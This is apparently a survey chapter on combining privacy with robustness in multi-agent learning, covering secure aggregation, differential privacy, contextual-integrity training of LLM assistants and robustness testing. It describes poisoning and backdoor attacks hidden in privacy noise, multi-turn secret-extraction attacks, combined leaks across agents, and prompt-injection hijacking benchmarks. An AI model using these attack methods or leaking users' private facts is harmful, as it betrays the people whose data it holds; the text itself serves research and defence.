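Dubey and Pentland (2020) encountered this conflict in a simple setting in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*. Their agents repeatedly choose among the same few actions and share information about the rewards they receive. Each agent sends noisy averages of its rewards to preserve privacy, but to protect against agents that lie, it sends every reward separately and the receivers compute a trimmed mean. Dubey and Pentland presented these designs as separate algorithms and left combining them for later work.

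A trimmed mean needs individual rewards, and sending these privately makes their average ten times noisier than sending only the average. One reward between 0 and 1 can change an average of 100 rewards by at most 0.01, so by the noise formula from the previous section, noise with a standard deviation of 0.097 gives ε = 0.5. If the agent sends the 100 rewards one by one, each needs noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, and the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.97.

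### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Secure aggregation lets a group compute a total without revealing who contributed what. Additive secret sharing is one way to do this. Suppose three drones hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each drone splits its number into three shares, two random and the third chosen so that all three add up to the number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other drones.

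| | Share for drone 1 | Share for drone 2 | Share for drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 splits 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| Drone 2 splits 7 | 62 | 9 | 36 |
| Drone 3 splits 2 | 25 | 44 | 33 |
| Column total | 18 | 11 | 84 |

Each drone announces its column total. The totals add up to 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the correct sum. Drone 2 learns nothing about drone 1's number from the 58 it received, because every share is equally likely whatever that number is. But drone 2 can subtract its own 7 from 13 and learn that the other two numbers add up to 6. If it colludes with drone 3, they can work out drone 1's number.

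*Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) uses this protocol to train a team. The method estimates the team's value as the sum of one estimate per agent. To update its own network, an agent needs only the total r + m₁ + m₂ + m₃ from its teammates, where r is the shared reward and mᵢ is agent i's discounted estimate for the next step minus its estimate for the current one. This total measures how wrong the team's prediction was. The agents compute it by secret sharing and keep their trajectories private.

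In a StarCraft battle of three marines against three, this team won about as often as one trained centrally on everybody's data. The secret sharing introduces only a rounding error. Adding differential privacy with ε = 2.9 lowered the team's win rate to 80% of the central method's. That figure is for the best version saved during training, since the policy fluctuated a lot as it trained.

The protocol assumes that every marine enters its true number. If one enters a wildly wrong mᵢ, the total is wrong, all three networks train on it, and the total doesn't show which marine caused the error. A server has the same problem under secure aggregation. In the earlier example, five drones reported 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20, and the median was 1.0. If the server receives only the total, −16, it can't compute the median.

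### The overhead of encrypted training

In principle, the group could compute the median, or any other rule, without revealing its inputs. Multi-party computation extends secret sharing from sums to arbitrary calculations, and homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers it can't read. The obstacle is the overhead these methods add. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024) notes that secret sharing has comparatively low overhead but suits only certain kinds of computation.

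*Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Supply Chains* (Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measures the overhead of two-party computation for a supplier and its retailer that learn prices and order quantities. Each company's critic uses both companies' stock levels and actions, which neither wants to show the other. One training iteration took 0.035 seconds with open data and 545.73 seconds under two-party computation, about 15,600 times as long. A single update of one company's policy network, on a batch of 128 examples, took 80 seconds and required 17.87 gigabytes of communication.

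Because encrypted training is slow, the researchers first trained on unencrypted simulated data for 9,900 epochs and encrypted only the last 20 epochs. At the measured speed, those 20 epochs (800 iterations) take about five days. With encryption, the simulated phase would have taken almost seven years if its epochs were equally long.

Compared with sharing no data, the encrypted phase cut waste by 68% and raised the study's measure of joint profit by 42%. But the supplier's average reward fell from 6.1 to 2.5, while the retailer's rose from −2.9 to 0.2. A supplier that foresaw this would have good reason to refuse to take part or to enter false stock levels. The protocol does not protect against false inputs. It assumes that both companies follow the rules, though they may try to learn each other's data.

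Encryption needs far fewer resources when agents share less. In *PP-MARL* (Yuan, Chung and Fu, 2022), three drones learn to provide network coverage to three places, and each sends a central node only its own value estimates. Homomorphic encryption raised the traffic from 0.03 to 1.03 megabytes, mostly because it can't handle the usual non-linear steps in a neural network. The agents therefore have to decrypt intermediate results, apply those steps themselves and encrypt the results again. Replacing the non-linear steps with linear ones brought the traffic back to 0.03 megabytes but lowered average coverage per episode from 9.4 places to 8.8, compared with 5.5 without any sharing.

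Robust rules would add to this overhead. Fan and colleagues' filter measures the distance between every pair of updates. For 100 agents, that means 4,950 distances, each calculated over every weight in the network. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider such rules to require too much computation under encryption and look for a check that needs no comparison between agents.

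### Checking an update without opening it

One way to combine privacy with protection against poisoning is to limit the size of each update without revealing it. The agent first sends a commitment, which fixes a number without showing it. The server can combine the commitments to check that the hidden numbers add up to the announced total. The agent also attaches a range proof, which shows cryptographically that the hidden number lies between two limits and reveals nothing else about it. The server drops any update whose proof fails.

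With a limit of 2 on the size of each report, the drone that sent −20 would have to send −2 instead. The average of the five reports would then be 0.4, compared with −3.2 without the limit. The policy would move in the right direction, but by less than half the proper amount.

Lycklama and colleagues tested such limits on image classifiers. In one test, a single attacker among 30 participants multiplied its update by 30 and implanted a backdoor in one round, so that the model misread sevens as ones. A limit on the overall length of each update stopped this attack and three versions of it adapted to the limit. The limit was much less effective against backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Few honest participants have examples of these, so their updates barely correct the error. For the courier firm, the equivalent would be a policy that behaves badly only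 above one rarely visited rooftop.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), an agent combines its range proofs into one whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. The agent must still send a separate commitment for every weight, so a network with 100,000 weights needs 100,001 commitments, including one for the update's length. The scheme can also use group signatures to prevent one agent from submitting several updates under different names. *Armadillo* (2025) provides similar proofs of an update's length for a single server, and *ByzSFL* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which include range proofs, to extend robust aggregation to the encrypted setting.

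Another option is to split each update between several servers, which check it together. This is more efficient, but it protects privacy only if the servers don't collude, and Lycklama and colleagues doubt that many deployments can arrange that. The checks add overhead here too. According to *PINE* (2023), one earlier implementation needed at least 16 times as much communication as secret sharing without checks.

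### Lies that look like noise

Noise causes a different problem, because the server sees every report but can't tell an honest one from a false one. Suppose ten agents each report a number between 0 and 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, which gives ε = 0.5 for one round. If a compromised agent adds a further 9.7 to its report, the report still looks ordinary, because honest noise exceeds 9.7 in magnitude about a third of the time.

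Without the noise, the server could reject any value outside 0 to 1, and one liar could shift the average by at most 0.1. With the noise, the liar shifts it by 0.97, almost the whole scale. This hardly matters in a single round, because the noise in the average is about 3.1. Over 100 rounds, the noise averages out to about 0.3, but the bias is still 0.97. The median is only slightly better, shifting by 0.86 in a large group with the same share of liars.

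A server that keeps records across rounds can detect a liar more easily than one that checks each round separately. Over 100 rounds, the liar's own average is 9.7 too high, while chance alone would shift it by only about 0.97. To stay hidden, the liar would have to cut its shift to about 0.97 per report, which would bias the group's average by 0.097, well below the remaining noise. Three liars doing the same would bias it by 0.29, about equal to the noise.

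This defence requires the server to trace reports to their senders, which secure aggregation prevents. It also requires a stable standard for what an honest report looks like, but in reinforcement learning the correct update changes as the policies improve, so a long record is harder to interpret.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023) studies this kind of attack on agents that learn by advising one another. Each agent shares its estimates of the value of actions, with noise added for privacy, and a detector flags advice that strays too far from the usual values. Because the noise also affects honest advice, the detector has to tolerate larger deviations, and malicious advisers exploit that tolerance. In a ten-by-ten grid with ten agents and ε = 1, agents without attackers needed an average of 7.5 steps to reach their goal after 5,000 episodes of training. With two of the ten agents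 malicious, they needed 11.3 steps (51% more), and with four malicious they needed 12.4 (64% more), so the first two attackers caused most of the increase.

Federated training has the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that existing defences catch attackers who skip the privacy step but miss those who comply with it, because the noise added in that step masks what makes their updates unusual. An attack designed around this effect succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six leading defences, on image and text data. The countermeasures the researchers tried made the trained models substantially less useful.

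### The price of having both

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy a group must give up. Their server follows the protocol but is curious, so every agent has to protect its data before sending anything. There are n agents, f of them compromised, and each holds m records. The model has d weights, and G measures how much the honest agents' gradients differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the training error in the worst case is at least

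d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + (f/n)·G².

The first term is due to privacy alone, the third to robustness alone, and the middle term to combining them. The middle term equals the first multiplied by f/d, so for a network with 10,000 weights and three compromised agents it is only 0.03% as large as the first. By this measure, privacy and robustness conflict much less than the noise example suggests.

However, reaching that bound requires an unusual aggregation rule, which considers every group of n − f updates, measures how widely each group spreads in its most variable direction, and averages the group with the smallest spread. There are 120 groups to check when three of ten agents are compromised, and about 3 × 10²⁵ when 30 of 100 are. For practical rules such as the median, the extra error in the known guarantees is d times as large, which makes it f times the error from privacy alone instead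 of a tiny fraction of it.

Ten times as many records per agent would cut the first two error terms a hundredfold but leave the third unchanged, so a drone with unusual data from a windy coast would still be hard to distinguish from a malicious one. Allouah and colleagues prove that their method matches the bound for well-behaved problems with a single minimum and fixed datasets. Reinforcement learning doesn't have a single minimum, and its datasets aren't fixed because the agents' data changes with their policies.

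### When privacy helps

The opposing view is that differential privacy itself protects against poisoning, because it limits how much any one contributor, honest or not, can change the result. Suppose a trusted learner trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 per trajectory. Replacing one trajectory can lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, and replacing k of them by at most e^(0.1k). If clean training gives an average return of 10, and returns are never negative, then five poisoned trajectories can't push the average below 10 × e^(−0.5), or about 6.1. With 50 poisoned trajectories, the guaranteed average falls to about 0.07, which is too low to be useful. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses tools from differential privacy to certify policies learned from stored data.

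In *More Than Privacy*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that private mechanisms reduce the harm a malicious agent does to a group by sharing false knowledge. They also list multi-agent reinforcement learning among the areas where differential privacy can improve performance. Lei and colleagues describe a private mechanism for advice between agents, which adds noise to accumulated rewards.

For example, suppose a drone must choose among four advisers, each with a score q between 0 and 1. Three honest ones score 0.6, and a liar claims 1. A drone that always picks the highest score always follows the liar. Under the exponential mechanism, a standard method for making choices privately, the drone picks each adviser with probability proportional to e^(εq/2). With ε = 1, it follows the liar 29% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. With ε = 10, it does so 71% of the time. But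 an adviser that deserved its score of 1 would also be chosen only 29% of the time at ε = 1. The mechanism protects the drone by making its choice nearly independent of the scores, which is worthwhile when bad advice is much more harmful than good advice is useful.

Whether noise helps or hurts depends mainly on who adds it. Allouah and colleagues cite results from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness support each other when the server is trusted. They also cite work in which privacy and robustness don't interfere with each other if the attacker can corrupt data only before an honest device adds the noise. A hacked sensor behind such a device can still report only numbers between 0 and 1, but an attacker who controls the device itself can choose the noise.

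The table compares the options for ten agents that report numbers between 0 and 1. The options that add noise use ε = 0.5 for one round.

| Arrangement | Shift one liar can cause in the average | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Server sees all reports and checks their range | 0.1 | None |
| The same, and the server adds noise to the result | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Each agent adds all its own noise | 0.97 or more | 3.1 |
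| Secure aggregation without checks | Unlimited | None |
| Secure aggregation with range proofs | 0.1 | None |
| The same, and each agent adds a share of the noise | About 1 | 0.97 |

In the last row, each agent adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 3.1, because the server sees only the total and the noise from all ten agents combines to the required 9.7. This gives the accuracy of a trusted server without having to trust it. However, the range proofs have to allow for honest noise of up to about 9, or three standard deviations, so a dishonest agent can shift its value by that much and still pass. The method in the fifth row appears to perform best, but the exact total it publishes can still reveal information about individuals, especially in a small group.

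None of these arrangements stops the attacks and leaks that work through the shared environment. In Mukherjee and colleagues' supply chain, for example, encryption hides the retailer's stock level, but the supplier still receives the retailer's orders and can learn from them when stock is running low.

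## Training agents to disclose only what the task needs

A model trained with perfect privacy can still reveal one person's secrets to another. Suppose Ana, a dispatcher at the courier firm, has chest pains and asks her software assistant to book a heart specialist and arrange the time off. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about its training data. That noise doesn't protect what is in the assistant's prompt, including the email that morning that mentioned her chest pains. The assistant can't withhold this information from everyone, because the clinic needs to know why Ana is coming.

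Giving the assistant less to read helps only partly. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant may have broad access to a user's files, which mix facts the task needs with facts it doesn't. The assistant has to learn to tell them apart.

### Five elements of a disclosure

Contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, judges a disclosure by five elements. When the assistant writes to the clinic, they are:

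- the sender, Ana's assistant acting for her;
- the recipient, the clinic's agent;
- the subject, the person the information is about, here Ana;
- the type of information, such as her symptoms;
- the condition of transfer, such as medical confidentiality.

Changing one element can make a proper disclosure improper. Here only the recipient changes:

| Information | To the clinic's agent | To the employer's agent |
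|---|---|---|
| Name | Share | Share |
| Time of the appointment | Share | Share |
| Chest pains | Share | Withhold |
| Insurance number | Share | Withhold |
| Payroll number | Withhold | Share |

The subject of the information and the conditions for sharing it matter too. If Ana's files mention a colleague's heart operation, the assistant should tell neither agent, because the colleague hasn't agreed to share it. If the employer pays for sick leave only with proof, that condition may justify sending a doctor's certificate that omits the diagnosis.

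### A reward for telling enough

Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 invent about 700 cases. Each began with a random setting (email or chat), a domain such as healthcare or work, and a condition of transfer. GPT-4 expanded this into a task with two lists, one of information the task requires and one of information it should not reveal. It then filled in names, numbers and old conversations under neutral labels, so that no label gave away what was private. The model in training sees all the information mixed together, reasons about each item and writes a message. Its reward is

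R = (required items present / all required items) − (restricted items present / all restricted items),

or −1 if the reply breaks the required format.

Suppose the message to Ana's employer must include her name, the date, the hours and her payroll number, and must leave out the chest pains and the insurance number.

| Reply | Required | Restricted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the four required items only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
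| Gives all six items | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Says nothing, in the correct format | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

A reply that discloses nothing scores no higher than one that discloses everything, so training pushes the model away from both. But the formula gives the same score, 0.5, to a reply with all four required items plus the chest pains and to one with only Ana's name and the date. The leak is harder to fix, because the employer can ask for a missing payroll number but Ana can't take back the news about her heart. Lan and colleagues tried other weights. Counting omissions a quarter as much as leaks had little effect on one model's leakage in an outside test, which was 32.3% instead of 33.7%.

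Training used the group comparison described earlier, with 16 replies to each prompt. The table shows the percentage of test cases before and after training.

| Model | Nothing restricted revealed | Everything required included | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |

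These are large gains from a small dataset, though both Qwen models still got about half the cases wrong in one way or the other.

The skill also carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 cases that look different from the training data. In each, an agent has already searched someone's messages or notes and must take the final action, such as sending an email. A language model judges whether the action leaks anything sensitive and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3. For Qwen2.5-7B, leakage fell from 50.3% to 44.8% with a prompt to reason about contextual integrity, and to 33.7% after training. Helpfulness rose from 1.99 to 2.13 with the prompt and to 2.08 after training. For Mistral-7B, the prompt cut helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17, while training raised it to 1.84 and reduced leakage among helpful replies from 52.1% to 29.6%.

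The reward detects disclosures by matching exact strings, and the published examples show why this is a weakness. In one, a user wants to book a restaurant for a private event, and the restricted string for her medical notes is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee". A message telling the restaurant that she has diabetes would not be penalized. The restricted list also includes the word "private", which stands for one of her conversations, so an appropriate message about a "private event" would lose part of its reward.

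The reward also checks only the final message. The reasoning that precedes the message lists Ana's secrets one by one, so any other agent that can read it learns them all.

### Preferences passed back through a team

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, try to avoid that exposure by training models to protect privacy without writing out an analysis first. In their system, a generator drafts the message, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner writes the final version.

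Only the final message gets a score, so the method has to estimate how much each earlier step contributed. For every case, the generator writes four drafts, the verifier writes four critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes four final messages for each critique, making 64 final messages. The value of a critique is the average score of the four messages that follow it. If those score 1, 1, 0.6 and −1, the critique has a value of 0.4. Responses with a value of at least 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad. The method then pairs each good response with a bad one to the same prompt to form a training example.

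The score treats privacy as a precondition. Let L be the share of sensitive items that a message leaks and H its helpfulness from 0 to 1. In the main experiments the score is

- b + (1 − b)·H² if nothing leaks;
- −min(√L + H², 1) if anything leaks.

A fully helpful message that leaks anything scores −1, whereas under Lan and colleagues' reward its score could still be positive. The setting b is the score for a useless message that leaks nothing, and it controls the results. The judge grades helpfulness on four levels, so the formula determines the lowest grade at which a final message that leaks nothing counts as good. The last two columns show results for Llama-3.1-8B on 99 held-out PrivacyLens cases.

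| b | Lowest grade that counts as good | Leakage | Average helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 0 | Excellent | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5% | 0.64 |

With b at 0, the team became more helpful but leaked more than it had before training. With b at 0.5, a message that achieves nothing counts as a good example, and the team became less helpful than it had been before training. At the two settings in between, the team became more helpful and leaked less.

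PrivAct's training step differs from reinforcement learning proper. In Lan and colleagues' method, the model keeps writing new replies as it improves, and each one receives a reward. PrivAct collects its responses once and then uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the good response in each pair relative to the bad one. This is simpler and more stable to run, but if the model starts leaking in a new way during training, nothing scores the new leak. Some of the models learned from pairs that another model had written. The pairs also don't record how much worse the bad response is, so a catastrophic leak and a slightly unhelpful message both count as bad.

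The paper's headline result is that PrivAct's leakage rate was 12.32 percentage points lower than another defence's, but that defence leaked more than the untrained model. Compared with the untrained Mistral-7B team, PrivAct reduced leakage from 20.0% to 11.4% and raised helpfulness from 0.84 to 0.86. When each case was attempted ten times, at least one attempt still leaked in 46% of cases, down from 58%. The helpfulness gain is doubtful. The judge was itself a Mistral-7B model, and when Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same comparison, leakage fell from 28.8% to 21.0% but helpfulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.47.

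### When the other agent keeps talking

Both methods train an assistant to write one message. In practice, the clinic's agent will reply, ask about Ana's medication and suggest another date, and the assistant could disclose too much each time it answers.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reveal facts they should withhold, using 4,410 pairings of invented people and tasks. Each agent held about 147 facts about its own user, and neither was trying to extract information from the other. With no privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in a one-turn conversation and 4.9% over six turns. This threefold rise was the largest. Llama 3.1 8B leaked about 1.4 times as much over six turns as in one, and Qwen3-8B-Thinking leaked no more over six turns than in one. Most leaks came in the first two turns,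 so ending conversations early would have limited benefit.

Models that did more of the task also leaked more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared about 40% of the facts its tasks needed and about 4% of the facts it should have withheld. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 25% and 1%. Instructions to follow contextual integrity reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage over six turns to 2.8% but made no difference to Llama's, which was already below 1%. A prompt emphasizing that the task must succeed raised leakage by 39% on average, even though it also included an instruction not to share private information.

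A questioner designed to extract the secret succeeds far more often. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an attacking model planned its questions over many turns and adapted them to the answers. It obtained the protected fact in up to 75% of conversations, including cases where carefully written one-shot attacks failed. The risk per turn was highest after 10 to 20 exchanges, beyond the six turns that Sharma and colleagues tested. An attacker with 70 billion parameters was nearly twice as likely to succeed as one with 8 billion. Sometimes the attacker inferred the secret from what the agent did and didn't say, even though the agent never stated it.

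### Harmless pieces of a secret

The questioner can also spread its questions over several agents. Suppose the employer's agent asks a calendar agent when Ana is away and is told Tuesday from 9 to 11. A travel agent reports a taxi to 14 Mill Street at 8:40, and a directory agent identifies that address as a heart clinic. None of the three has mentioned Ana's health, and each answer might pass a test of contextual integrity on its own.

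Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. In one, a list of customer numbers and names, a purchase log and a set of insurance claims together reveal that a man with no diagnosis is monitoring his heart. The attacker was given a correct plan of what to ask, so the test measures whether the agents stop the attack, not how easily an attacker could devise the plan. When agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned only from their own data, the attacker failed in 34% of cases. When each agent tried to guess what the questioner knew and wanted, the attacker failed in 97%, but the success rate for harmless requests that also needed several agents fell from 66% to 53%.

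A vote in which any agent could block a reply worked better. The agents pooled the history of questions and answers before voting. The attacker then failed in 90% of cases, and harmless requests succeeded in 70%. However, this defence needs a list of the dangerous combinations in advance, and the pooled history would be valuable to an attacker. PrivAct's training on single messages helped much less. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on the same scenarios, the share in which the team both blocked the harmful request and answered the harmless one rose from 42.4% to at most 46.3%.

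Reinforcement learning can penalise combined leaks directly. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, trained a single research agent that reads a company's private documents and also searches the web, where an observer sees its queries. A classifier P estimates the probability that a set of queries gives away something private. For a new batch of queries w, and the recent queries W that include it, the penalty is the larger of

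- max(0, P(w) − 0.5), for what the batch leaks alone;
- max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)), for what it adds to the earlier ones.

If the earlier queries score 0.3 and the new batch scores 0.2 on its own, but the two together score 0.9, the first amount is zero and the second is 0.4. The penalty falls on the new batch because adding it raised the combined score. If the earlier queries had already scored 0.8, the penalty for the new batch would be only 0.1.

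Training for task success alone raised the share of fully solved tasks from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it also raised leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more. With the penalty added, the agent fully solved 58.1% of tasks and leakage fell to 6.5%. It still made more web searches than the original agent, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. In this task at least, the link between capability and leakage came from what the training rewarded, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' view that the link is a structural feature of current agents.

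The observer here only reads queries and can't question the agent, and the classifier doesn't adapt as the agent changes. None of these training methods uses a questioner that learns alongside the assistant, as attackers do in self-play.

### Who decides what counts as a leak

A language-model judge can catch paraphrases that a string match misses, but judges disagree. Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge on 100 tasks. It found leaks in 14.3% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 7.3% for the original judge, although both judges' results showed a large improvement from training.

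Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected 3,516 annotations from 599 annotators, who compared pairs of agents' messages and marked what each leaked or left out. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a message leaked information. Four language-model judges, working alone, had an average agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement rose to 0.71 when they could read what people had written about other replies to the same case.

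Tamber and colleagues then used such a judge as a reward. The judge is given the human annotations for a case and compares new replies with one another. Replies much shorter than the reference replies lose points, to keep the agent from simply saying very little. They compared this approach with Lan and colleagues' method and with a reward model trained on the annotators' choices. The results below, in percent of cases, are for the small model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

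| Training | Leaks | Leaves out needed facts | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| String matching | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Trained reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| Judge that reads annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

The first two methods reduced leaks partly by withholding information the task needed. For example, an assistant that doesn't tell the clinic about Ana's chest pains protects her privacy, but she may not get an urgent appointment as a result. The comparison somewhat favours the last method, because the string-matching version trained on its own synthetic cases, while the other two trained on cases like those in the test.

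Larger models did better but were still far from reliable. With a privacy prompt, GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.5% of cases and left out needed facts in 17.5%. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which agents tend to leak, so these rates are higher than we would expect in everyday use.

Some of the disagreement between annotators is about values, so better judges won't remove it. One dispatcher may want her manager to know about a heart condition in case she collapses at work, while another may fear losing her job. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people, from privacy fundamentalists to the unconcerned, and used the average of the answers as labels. An assistant trained on such an average will be wrong for many individual users. When people disagree about whether a fact should be shared, the assistant would do better to ask Ana.

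### After the clinic knows

Suppose the assistant correctly tells only the clinic about the chest pains. The clinic's agent can still leak this information, for example by mentioning cardiology when the employer's agent calls to confirm the appointment. Under contextual integrity, this is a new disclosure, with the clinic as sender and the employer as recipient, and it violates the condition under which the clinic received the information.

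Models are bad at keeping such confidences. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on ConfAIde, a benchmark in which the model plays a confidant with a reason to tell a third person someone else's secret. Mistral-7B's failure rate in free responses fell from 95% to 84% after training as a refiner, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at 72%. Training helped in one PrivacyLens case, where a congregant asks a member of the clergy how the community is doing. The untrained model revealed a woman's confidential troubles, while the trained one shared the community's news without mentioning them.

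Ana's assistant has no incentive to prevent such a leak, because its reward covers only its own messages. PrivAct can pass a score back from the final message to earlier agents because one developer trains the whole team. The clinic's agent belongs to someone else, so Ana's assistant can state the condition of transfer but can't train the clinic's agent to respect it.

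## Testing whether the trained group is robust

The researchers who proposed the training methods above mostly also chose the attacks that tested them. A firm that is about to put a team into service needs its own test. It should freeze the agents' policies and then take these steps in order:

1. Measure normal performance, with no attack.
2. Apply each kind of disturbance separately, first to all agents and then to one, and keep the results apart.
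3. Train a new attacker against the frozen team, within the threat model.
4. Vary the number of compromised agents, the layout of the team and the role that the attacker takes over.
5. Stop the disturbance and measure how well the team recovers.
6. Measure leakage, including leakage through internal messages and shared memory.
7. Repeat the whole test on teams from separate training runs.

### Normal performance first

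A team of agents can resist attacks simply because it is bad at following instructions. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used systems of language-model agents with 1,356 attack cases. On medical questions, attempts to hijack CAMEL, one of the six, never succeeded. But CAMEL answered only 7% of those questions correctly without an attack, compared with 57% to 70% for the other systems tested on them. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL often failed to carry out the injected instructions, just as it failed at its real tasks. The benchmark *TAMAS* (2025) includes 100 harmless scenarios alongside its 300 attacks, which makes such teams easier to spot.

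The firm should also test a single agent on those of the same tasks that one agent could do alone. In the distributed-training study by Chen and colleagues, one Qwen3-8B model alone gave harmful answers to 59.1% of the requests in a standard test set. The rate was 81.7% for a chain of four copies and 86.7% for a hierarchy of four, though neither team had a compromised agent. Someone who tested only the teams would have blamed the model for harm that the arrangement added. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, audited 44 security evaluations of language-model teams and found 21 for which a single-agent comparison would have been informative, but only six included one.

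### Robustness and resilience

A team may do well during a disturbance and badly after it, or the reverse. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore measures the two separately. For a policy π and a disturbance u drawn from a set of possible ones:

- robustness = E_u [ expected return of π while u continues ]
- resilience = E_u [ expected return of π from the state s_u, with no further disturbance ]

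Here s_u is the state in which the disturbance left the team. Suppose the firm's drones get a return of 18 on a calm day and 12 in a steady wind. Their robustness is then 12. If the wind scatters them and then drops, and they get a return of 16 from their scattered positions, their resilience is 16. Both measures are averages over disturbances, so neither is a security value.

Two examples from the study show that a group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the first, small misleading changes to the observations of two quadrotors stopped them from holding their positions, although they still got near their goals. Once the changes stopped, they flew to their goals normally, so they were resilient but not robust. In the second, two quadrotors coped with extra and larger obstacles, with only minor collisions. But when they started close to the goal, in the state the disturbance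 had left them in, they accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle. They were robust but not resilient, probably because they had learned to approach the goal from further away.

The study covers 18 tasks in four environments: robot hands that handle objects together, swarms of quadrotors, traffic control, and voltage control in power grids. The researchers trained teams without disturbances, using three standard algorithms. Starting from default settings, they changed one of 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network) at a time, which gave 34 variants. They then stopped training and tested the teams under 13 disturbances.

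| Target | Forms of disturbance | Scope | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; the most misleading change at each step; changes chosen by a learned attacker | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions; the worst action at each step; actions chosen by a learned attacker | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Environment | Altered masses, speeds, obstacles and so on, with the worst of 50 episodes reported | Everyone | 1 |

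Each team went through 27 evaluations: one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. Five training runs for each combination of 18 tasks and 34 variants produced 3,060 teams, which makes 82,620 experiments if each evaluation counts as one. The experiments took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

### Why each disturbance needs its own test

Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best normal performance also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances became more damaging, so good performance under normal conditions is poor evidence of how a team will handle a serious attack.

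Teams that withstood changes to their actions also did not reliably withstand changes to their observations or environment, and robustness to a small disturbance of all agents did not carry over to a larger disturbance of one agent. Teams trained with MADDPG, which adds noise to agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with the other two algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, coped better with disturbed observations.

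The study calls these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", but its statistical tests showed only that results correlated significantly less between types than within a type, not that the correlation was zero. The practical advice is still not to rely on an average across types, because an average of 60 would hide that a team scored 90 under disturbed actions and 30 under disturbed observations.

Language-model teams have the same problem when attackers have different goals. One simple defence repeats the user's task after any outside content. On coding tasks, An and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of hijacking attacks on the MetaGPT system from 79% to 10%, but raised that of information theft from 60% to 72%. Testing only for hijacking would have missed this increase. Repeating the task reinforced the theft instructions because they were part of what looked like the legitimate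 task.

### What tuning alone can do

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter affected performance more than changing the algorithm. Several common settings did harm on average.

| Setting | What it does | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | All agents use one network | Harmful |
| GAE | Blends rewards over several steps with the critic's predictions to judge an action | Harmful |
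| PopArt | Rescales the values that the critic learns to predict | Harmful |
| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved version instead of the last | Helpful |
| Faster critic | Lets the critic learn faster than the policies | Helpful |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a small signal through parts of the network that would otherwise shut off | Helpful |

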